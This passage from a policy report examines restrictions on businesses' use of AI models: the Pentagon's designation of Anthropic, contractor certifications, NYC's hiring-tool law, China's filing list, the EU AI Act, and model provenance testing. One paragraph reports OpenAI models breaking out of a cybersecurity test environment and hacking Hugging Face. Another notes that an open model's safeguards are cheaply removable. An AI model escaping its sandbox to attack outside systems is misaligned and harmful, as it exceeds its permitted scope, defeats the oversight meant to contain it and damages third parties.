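The two courts applied laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

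### Conflicting forms for contractors

Contractors had to act long before the courts had finished, and at first it was unclear what they could still do with Claude. Wiley reports that government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that the designation under Section 3252 let contractors keep using Claude for non-military work. They could also use it under a general licence as a tool to write software for a military system, the lawyers conceded.

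The concession about writing software did not apply to the 2018 Act, and the clause that usually enforces that Act forbids using a banned product to perform a contract. But it was unclear whether the clause applied to Anthropic. Wiley noted in April that the government had not issued an exclusion order against the company under the Act. In July, Mayer Brown wrote only that the designation "may trigger" the duties in the clause.

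By then, about seven weeks before the removal deadline, contractors were receiving demands to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. Mayer Brown found that the forms' deadlines, scope and wording varied between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency. Some forms had separate boxes for a contractor that "does" or "does not" use the products, and Mayer Brown saw wording that would arguably have let a contractor tick either one.

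Prime contractors, the companies that hold contracts directly with the government, added to the confusion by writing their own forms for subcontractors. A subcontractor that supplied several prime contractors could receive different forms in the same week.

Besides asking about the company's own use of Claude, some questionnaires asked whether any supplier further down the chain used it and whether the company planned to adopt it. One type of form required subcontractors either to certify that a comprehensive audit of their systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or to admit using them and attach a plan to remove them all by a fixed date. The standard clause requires no audit, and some of the contracts did not contain the clause at all. Many questionnaires also cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something important.

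Mayer Brown advised contractors to respond promptly but not to certify more than they had checked. It recommended that they sort their uses of Claude into work on a government contract, internal systems that support such work, and purely commercial activities, and then state which contracts their answer covers. It also advised them to keep records of any delays or extra costs from removing Claude, because they might be able to recover the money from the government.

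Inconsistent forms weaken the threat of liability. Suppose the engineering firm certifies that it "does not use Anthropic products in performance of the contract", but an employee uses Claude to draft the monthly progress report. The certification is false only if writing the report counts as performing the contract. The same answer would plainly be false on another customer's form that asks about any use anywhere in the company. One standard sentence for all contractors would make it easier to prove that an answer is false, and honest contractors would know what they were signing.

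### How contractors responded

Some large contractors began preparing before the formal designation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin on 25 February how much they relied on Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed would follow the government's direction and look to other AI providers. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI vendor.

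Lawyers interviewed for Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026) expected contractors to remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court. Smaller companies also acted quickly. The investment firm J2 Ventures said in a statement relayed by Capital Brief that 10 of its portfolio companies had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. J2's managing partner said most of them were involved in large defence contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly.

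Some companies gave up no more than they had to. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the rule let the company keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. J2's statement also concerned only defence uses.

The evidence of caution beyond what the rule requires comes mainly from the forms that prime contractors wrote and from legal advice. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely can make business sense because a contractor that has removed Claude everywhere can truthfully sign any version of the form, while one that keeps it for private work has to show each customer that this work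 is separate from its government work.

A broad ban is also easier for the government to administer. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every way each prime contractor might use Claude.

The quick response to the Anthropic designation is limited evidence that contractors would comply with a ban on open-weight models. Claude is a hosted model, so its providers' records could expose a false certification. Lockheed could also switch to another provider fairly easily. A contractor that saves a lot of money by running a private copy of DeepSeek has more to lose by complying and is harder to catch.

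### Penalties and the value of federal business

Mayer Brown's guide warns that careless answers could have serious legal consequences, but it names no contractor that had paid a penalty for using Claude. Any penalties under either ban would probably take time to impose. Contractors were still receiving the Anthropic forms in July, and DHS published the DeepSeek order only in October. If an insider has already sued under the False Claims Act, the case may still be under seal.

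Cybersecurity is a close precedent because contractors also make promises about computer systems that their customers can't see. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by a former cybersecurity executive, who alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with the security requirements in its federal contracts. No court decided that the company was liable, but the case shows that an insider can bring a hidden technical violation to the government's attention and make it costly.

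Losing the government as a customer may be a greater threat than a penalty. The threat's effectiveness depends on how much federal business is worth to the company and how much of the company the ban covers. Suppose DeepSeek saves the engineering firm $100,000 a year on government work and $300,000 on private work. Without the model, the government work would still earn the firm $200,000 a year. If the ban covers only government work, complying costs the firm $100,000 a year but lets it keep the $200,000.

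Under a company-wide ban like Section 889's, the firm would have to give up $300,000 in savings on private work to keep $200,000 in profit from the government. It would do better to leave government contracting and keep the model. If the government work earned it $2 million a year, it would comply with either ban.

A company-wide ban is easier to check than a ban that covers only government work, because a single copy of the model anywhere in the company can prove a violation. Under the narrower ban, the enforcer has to prove that the company used the model on a particular contract. But a company-wide ban leads companies that earn little from the government to stop supplying it, and the government may need some of them. The narrower ban keeps more of these suppliers. A company that sells nothing to the government, directly or as a subcontractor, has no reason to comply with either ban.

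### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended much wider restrictions. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models as an alternative.

The recommendations followed a seven-month investigation in which the committees received classified briefings and requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches them at a similar price. It also found that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted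 from American models, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the Chinese models behave. The investigation concentrated on three technology companies, so it provides little evidence of how many federal contractors use Chinese models.

Cursor is probably the most relevant of the three for contractors. A contractor whose programmers use a coding tool that runs on a Chinese model could break a ban without choosing that model. The contractor would depend on the toolmaker to disclose which model the tool runs on, and on the toolmaker's suppliers to have been honest.

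A ban on all Chinese models would stop a contractor from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi. It would also require contractors to recognize many more models, including all the adapted versions of Qwen. Contractors would need to know which models they are running before they could honestly certify compliance, and one group of the chairmen's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

Replacing the models would also be expensive. The chairmen write that it can take months of work, and companies would lose the savings that attracted them to the models. A government that wants contractors to comply quickly may have to accept higher prices or help pay for the change, as it did with Huawei's equipment.

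Some of the dangers the chairmen describe come from people a contract ban would not affect. They report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits by itself, and that its safeguards can be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions by an attacker who used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Keeping Chinese models out of a contractor's systems might protect the contractor from flaws in those models, but it would not stop someone else from using one to attack the contractor.

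The proposed ban for sensitive infrastructure would cover some companies that federal purchasing cannot influence. A local power company, for example, may have no federal contracts to lose, so Congress or a regulator would have to impose the ban on it directly.

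## Rules on AI use that bind every business

Few rules on AI apply directly to businesses in general. Those in force cover particular uses of AI or services that a company offers to the public, and most would not affect an engineering firm that runs DeepSeek privately. But they show what happens when a regulator has to enforce an AI rule against thousands of companies that have made no commitments to it.

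### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

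The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies by publishing it.

An employer that breaks the law owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. With a 1% chance of getting caught, an employer would expect to lose less than $5,500.

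Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

As Wright and colleagues explain, these figures can't show that most of the others were breaking the law. Where the students found no audit, the employer may not use a hiring tool at all, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may have sent its notices by email, put the audit on a page the students missed, or paid for an audit and kept the results to itself. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider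 finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

### Employers' discretion over coverage

Much of this uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a hiring tool. Under its rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a program's score therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same program's score and an interview equal weight does not. Applicants can't see how an employer weighs a score, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's judgment about whether the law applies to it.

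Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 told the researchers that the law did not apply to them. One other had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, so the law did affect at least one company.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence of discrimination. Arlen and Kraakman described the same difficulty with companies' monitoring of their own employees. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Several auditors told other researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

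Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) got similar results from a later and larger search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers erased the record of earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

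A ban on a restricted model could avoid some of this discretion if it were worded, for example, as "Do not run DeepSeek on company systems." A rule against "relying substantially" on DeepSeek would repeat New York's mistake, because each company could decide that its own reliance was minor.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

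The department relied mainly on complaints. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

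Better call routing would probably not have solved this, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. The BSA's informants, by contrast, had seen the unlicensed programs in the offices where they worked. If a regulator of restricted models relied on complaints from a company's customers, it would probably receive as few as New York did, so it would need reports from employees.

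The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the department could not have found a company that had ignored the law altogether.

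Sources disagree about how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the comptroller's findings, say that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department cited a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but that lack of evidence means little because it had hardly looked for any.

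The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, use the city's technical experts, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller's staff had identified.

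Enforcement may become stricter under the department's new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission who has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. If more employers publish audits in the coming year while the law stays the same, that would be some evidence that the threat of enforcement influences them.

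### China's list of approved services

China has something closer to a list of approved models. Its main rules on generative AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator. Filing is in principle only a way to put a service on record, but in practice it resembles approval because a provider must pass the regulator's review before its service appears on the official list.

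A company that offers its own model to the public *files* it with the national regulator. A company that builds an app on a model already on file, for example by sending users' questions to it over the internet, only has to *register* the app with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on mobile phones.

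Every app must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing or registration number. An app store, a customer or an inspector can check that number against the list without testing the model. This resembles software publishers' reliance on receipts, because a business either has a valid number or doesn't. A dishonest company could still display one model's number while running another.

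App stores have helped to enforce the rules. At the end of July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. It told their developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to 解 and 赵. The rules also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. OpenAI does not offer its models in mainland China, so a business that sells access to ChatGPT there risks breaking both Chinese rules and OpenAI's terms. A foreign open-weight model is not automatically forbidden, but under technical guidance from 2024, providers that build on another company's model were to choose one already on file.

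The penalties on public record are modest, and few of them clearly concern a failure to file:

- In 2024, the national regulator publicly named businesses that were helping people to reach ChatGPT, and local authorities penalized several website operators for offering unauthorized access to it and similar services (Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access*).
- Regulators in Chongqing penalized four AI providers for breaking the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law (MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*).
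- In April 2026, the national regulator acted against three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-generated content (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026)).
- The market regulator fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for selling a fake "official" ChatGPT, and another company 30,000 yuan over a website that offered to install DeepSeek (Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*).

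The reports of the first two cases give no amounts. The Shanghai company was fined for unfair competition because it had misled its customers, so its fine is little guide to the penalty for running an unfiled service. For most businesses, removal from the app stores is probably a greater threat than a fine. It ends their income from the app immediately, and the regulator doesn't have to calculate or collect anything.

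The list shows that a government can keep track of more than a thousand approved services and require others to build on them. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so readers can't tell from the list how many unfiled services go undetected.

The list also leaves out the hardest case, private use within an organization. The rules expressly exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the engineering firm were in Shanghai and its engineers ran an American open-weight model on the firm's own servers to write code, it would not have to file anything. Chinese regulators have many more powers over the internet than American regulators do, but they still chose to regulate services offered to the public, which they can see.

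### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what companies do with AI. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and sets duties for *high-risk* uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring. It does not list the models a business may or may not run. An engineering firm in Germany could use DeepSeek to write ordinary code without breaking the Act, but it would have duties if it used the same model to rank job applicants.

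The Act divides responsibility between deployers and *providers*, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or puts its own name on it, can become subject to the heavier duties of a provider.

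Employers in Europe will have less discretion than those in New York. European rules class a tool for evaluating applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, no matter how much weight the employer gives its score. Tools that do only minor preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people.

The maximum fines are far larger than New York's:

| Violation by a deployer | Maximum fine |
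|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching the duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving the authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore owe up to €60 million for breaching its duties as a deployer, while a small company with a turnover of €10 million could owe up to €300,000. The lower cap keeps a fine from ruining a small company, but it also weakens deterrence where detection is unlikely.

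Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in June EU governments gave final approval to a delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

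The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority can have fined a deployer for breaching them. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines for breaking them since August 2025, but it is unclear whether any has fined a deployer. The Act therefore shows how a legislature might divide responsibility between developers and users, but not yet whether large fines on users work.

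Gardhouse and colleagues expect enforcement to be difficult for AI agents. Most agents are not automatically high-risk, and a deployer may know little about the model underneath an agent it has bought. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this could slow them down when an agent causes harm. They also argue that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

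### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no general rule on which models a business may use, although officials have tried to introduce one. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes three attempts in 2025. The White House considered an executive order on hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese developers and also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all three attempts. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when the success of Kimi K3 revived the idea.

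*The hosting order* would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. For Airbnb, which uses Qwen on other companies' servers, that duty might have fallen on the cloud provider. The engineering firm would have been both host and user, so it would have carried the duty itself. A strict reading of "guarantee" would have amounted to a ban, because no company can honestly promise that any software is secure. A looser reading would have let companies keep the models and pay if there was a breach.

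*Blacklisting* would add developers to the Entity List. Axios writes that this would effectively bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. But the duty falls on the listed developer's American suppliers, and Coinbase runs a model from Zhipu, which is already on the list. A listing may still deter other businesses from using a developer's models. In July, the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were also "on the table" (Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Sanctions can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all, so they would come closer to imposing a duty on users.

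*The supply-chain rules* would have relied on the Commerce Department's power to block technology transactions that endanger national security. Axios does not report enough detail to show who would have had to comply. In 2024, the department used the same power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban applied to Kaspersky and its resellers, and customers who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty. That approach works for antivirus software, which becomes useless without regular updates, but a downloaded model keeps working for years.

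The government's voluntary review of new models puts even less pressure on users. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework the White House completed in August 2026 explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. One lobbyist told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were negotiating separately.

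Members of Congress have gone further, putting forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to the newsletter Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. Approval before release could keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading if the United States can enforce its laws against the developer, but it is much less useful once a foreign developer has published the weights.

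| US proposal | Who would have the duty? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order on hosting Chinese models | Host | Dropped, though officials could revive it |
| Entity List | American suppliers of the listed developer | In use, but not against most Chinese developers |
| Supply-chain rules | Unclear; in the Kaspersky case, the seller | Draft dropped |
| White House framework | Developer, if it volunteers | In operation for closed models |
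| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Mainly developer | Not law |

None of these proposals clearly makes an ordinary business liable for privately running a restricted model. The hosting order came closest, but only for companies that suffered a breach. If Congress wants to hold the engineering firm liable, it will have to impose a duty on users as well.

### Free speech and published weights

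A general ban on certain models might violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Americans also have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. An opponent of a ban could argue that published weights are also information, and that the government may not stop Americans from obtaining them just because they come from China.

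The main reply is that weights differ from source code, because a programmer can learn how source code works by reading it but can learn very little from reading billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley, writing about copyright, argue that nobody wrote the weights. If so, it is also harder to say whose speech they are. But researchers study published weights to understand how models work, so a ban on publishing or downloading them would restrict some scientific exchange.

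A rule about business use is easier to defend because it would forbid only running a model for commercial work. People could still publish the model, study it and criticize it. The court in *Junger* accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason and does not restrict more speech than it needs to.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government may rely on that case, but the court's main reason was that the app could give China data about millions of Americans. A model that runs on a company's own servers sends nothing to China, so the government would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes.

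The statute behind most sanctions also does not let the president block the import of "information or informational materials", and a company could argue that free model weights qualify. Courts have barely begun to consider such questions, so litigation over a ban would probably take years.

### Costs and competition

Opponents also argue that a general ban would cost companies too much and reduce competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that the laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months.

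This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the laboratories' safety arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong. Businesses that want cheap models also have a financial interest in playing down the risks.

Supporters of a ban could reply that the price of a model doesn't include the harm it may do to others, and that American developers would have more reason to build cheap open models if they didn't have to compete with Chinese ones. But companies would pay more until such models exist.

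The cost of a rule depends heavily on how many companies it covers. Suppose 1,000 companies each save $400,000 a year by using Chinese models, and 50 of them run power grids, hospitals or other sensitive systems. A general ban would cost $400 million a year. A ban covering only those 50 would cost $20 million a year and might prevent most of the harm, if that harm comes mainly from flaws in the models they use.

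### Defensive uses of open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but those models' safeguards hindered the work. The analysis involved real attack commands, and the providers couldn't tell whether a victim or an attacker was submitting them.

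Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave its systems. Agents built on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events and, by the company's account, did in hours what would usually take days. Uren, a cybersecurity writer, sees this case as one reason the US government should not ban foreign open-weight models outright. A ban on business use would stop defenders like Hugging Face from using the model, but criminals would still use it.

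The same lack of safeguards helps attackers, and Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack soon. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models. But this risk is mainly a reason to control the release of new models, because penalizing companies that already use GLM-5.2 would not stop attackers from using it.

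Defenders may not need Chinese models if they can get suitable American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to advanced models for finding software flaws. Under a similar arrangement, victims of an attack would need access within hours, and they would still have to send confidential data to an outside company unless the developer let them run the model themselves. A government that wanted a general ban could instead exempt emergency security work and require companies to report their use of a banned model afterwards. The exemption would also have to cover preparation, because a company can't install and test a model for the first time during an attack.

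## Proving which model a company used

An enforcer will have to prove that a particular company ran a particular model, whether the ban comes from a contract or a statute. The BSA could prove its cases by comparing a company's installed copies of software with its receipts.

An auditor who tried this at the engineering firm would first ask for receipts. DeepSeek's models are free, so there would be none, whether or not the firm had used them. The auditor would then look for installed copies. If the engineers run the model on rented servers, the firm's own machines won't have a copy. If the machines do have one, the engineers may have renamed the file or trained the model further, so that it no longer matches the file DeepSeek published. The model may also be built into another company's product, in which case even the firm's engineers may not know they are using it.

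### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A developer discovered within hours that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The developer inspected the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers and saw a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi, and a co-founder called the failure to mention it "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes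 the further training.

Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. But a business that subscribed to Cursor would have received an ordinary invoice from an American company, with no mention of Moonshot. Cursor had around 50,000 business customers at the time, though not all of them used Composer 2, because the tool also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a law had banned Kimi, some of these customers could have broken it without any way of knowing.

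The discovery also depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. In April, two House committee chairmen wrote to Cursor's maker about the model, as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes. Cursor kept the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

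### The evidence that remains

An investigator who can't subtract receipts from copies still has several other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Payments for rented servers, hosting or subscriptions | A free model on the company's own machines produces none |
| Cloud and access logs | Who downloaded a model or sent requests to it, and when | The company may have deleted them, or they may show only a name it chose |
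| Code repositories | Lines of code that load a model by name, with dates and authors | The code may never have run outside a test |
| File hashes | That a file is identical to one the developer published | Any change to the file produces a different hash |
| Staff testimony | Who installed the model, why, and who approved it | Witnesses forget, and some have a grudge |
| Supplier declarations | Which models are inside a purchased product | The supplier may be mistaken or dishonest |

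A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a match between a company's model file and DeepSeek's published file would be nearly conclusive evidence that the company used DeepSeek's model. A mismatch would be only weak evidence that it didn't, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the hash.

TechRepublic advises companies to record the source, version, licence, hashes, hosting location and owner of every model they use, including adapted versions. A company that did this could show an auditor its records. Without them, an investigator would have to combine other evidence. An invoice might show that the engineering firm rented suitable servers in March, a settings file from the same week might name a DeepSeek model, and a former engineer might testify that the team used it on a government project.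 None of these would be enough alone, but together they could well satisfy the civil standard of proof.

### AI bills of materials

Supplier declarations are the only practical evidence for most purchased products, so governments have tried to standardize them. An *AI bill of materials* is a list of the models and components inside a product, with their origins and versions. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum information such a list should contain. For each model, the supplier gives the name, version, producer, licence, hash and lineage, including any earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. The producers can include every company involved in training the model, so a complete list for Composer 2 would have named both Moonshot and Cursor.

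The G7 guidance is voluntary, but following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance builds on the ordinary software bill of materials, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires from manufacturers of products with digital elements. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in other countries publish the current international guidance on ordinary lists, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It allows suppliers to leave out files that are not code. A supplier could argue that model weights are such files, so a customer that wants to know about models should ask for the AI version.

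Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, are machine-readable, so a contractor with 300 suppliers could search all their lists for "DeepSeek" in a few seconds. That is much less work than sending 300 questionnaires.

The search will find only what the suppliers wrote down. A supplier can digitally sign its list, but the signature proves only who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. CISA's guidance doesn't cover checking whether a list is accurate and complete. The G7 group lets a supplier mark a hash as unknown if it has no access to the model file, which would be normal for a company using someone else's hosted model over the internet. Online products also change often. A coding tool could switch to a different model overnight, making last week's list wrong.

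CISA's nonbinding guidance asks suppliers to say whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. This helps an enforcer because a customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that withholds the name of its model, and a supplier that writes "unknown" when its engineers know the answer has made a false statement. If the contract treats the list as a certification, the supplier is liable for that statement. Without such liability, a supplier with something to hide has little reason to fill in the list honestly.

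### Identifying a model from its answers

An investigator who doubts a supplier's word can test the product itself. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only being able to send a model questions. It works because a model usually keeps many of the original patterns in its answers after further training.

Researchers tested whether a suspect model was derived from a particular parent model by sending both models short random prompts, chosen so that the next word was hard to guess, and recording how often the two continued with the same token. Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the researchers compared the suspect with a set of those too. They concluded that the suspect came from the parent only if it matched the parent significantly more often than it matched any other model in the comparison. For example,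 if a supplier's model matched DeepSeek's on 60% of 3,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 45%, the gap would be very unlikely to be chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged as derived really were (its *precision*), and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models (its *recall*). With more prompts, the test found more of the derived models but also flagged more models wrongly, because it began to pick up similarities between models that had merely learned from similar data. Precision was close to 100% when they tested for one suspected parent, as an investigator acting on a tip usually would, instead of searching through many.

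*Witness Overlap* (2026) repeated the test on 176 other models. It found 146 of 160 derived models and flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs as related.

These results may be too optimistic for commercial products, which usually add their own instructions to a user's question. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several tests on 770 pairs of models, using the prompt format recommended for each model. When set to flag no more than 1% of unrelated pairs as related, the method from Nikolić and colleagues identified only 19% of the related pairs. It did far better when both models received plain text.

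Their own test, Stemma, found 87.8%. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two students make the same strange mistakes. Stemma found 93.5% in a second trial, in which the researchers varied the instructions and settings around the models. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

### Identifying a model from its weights

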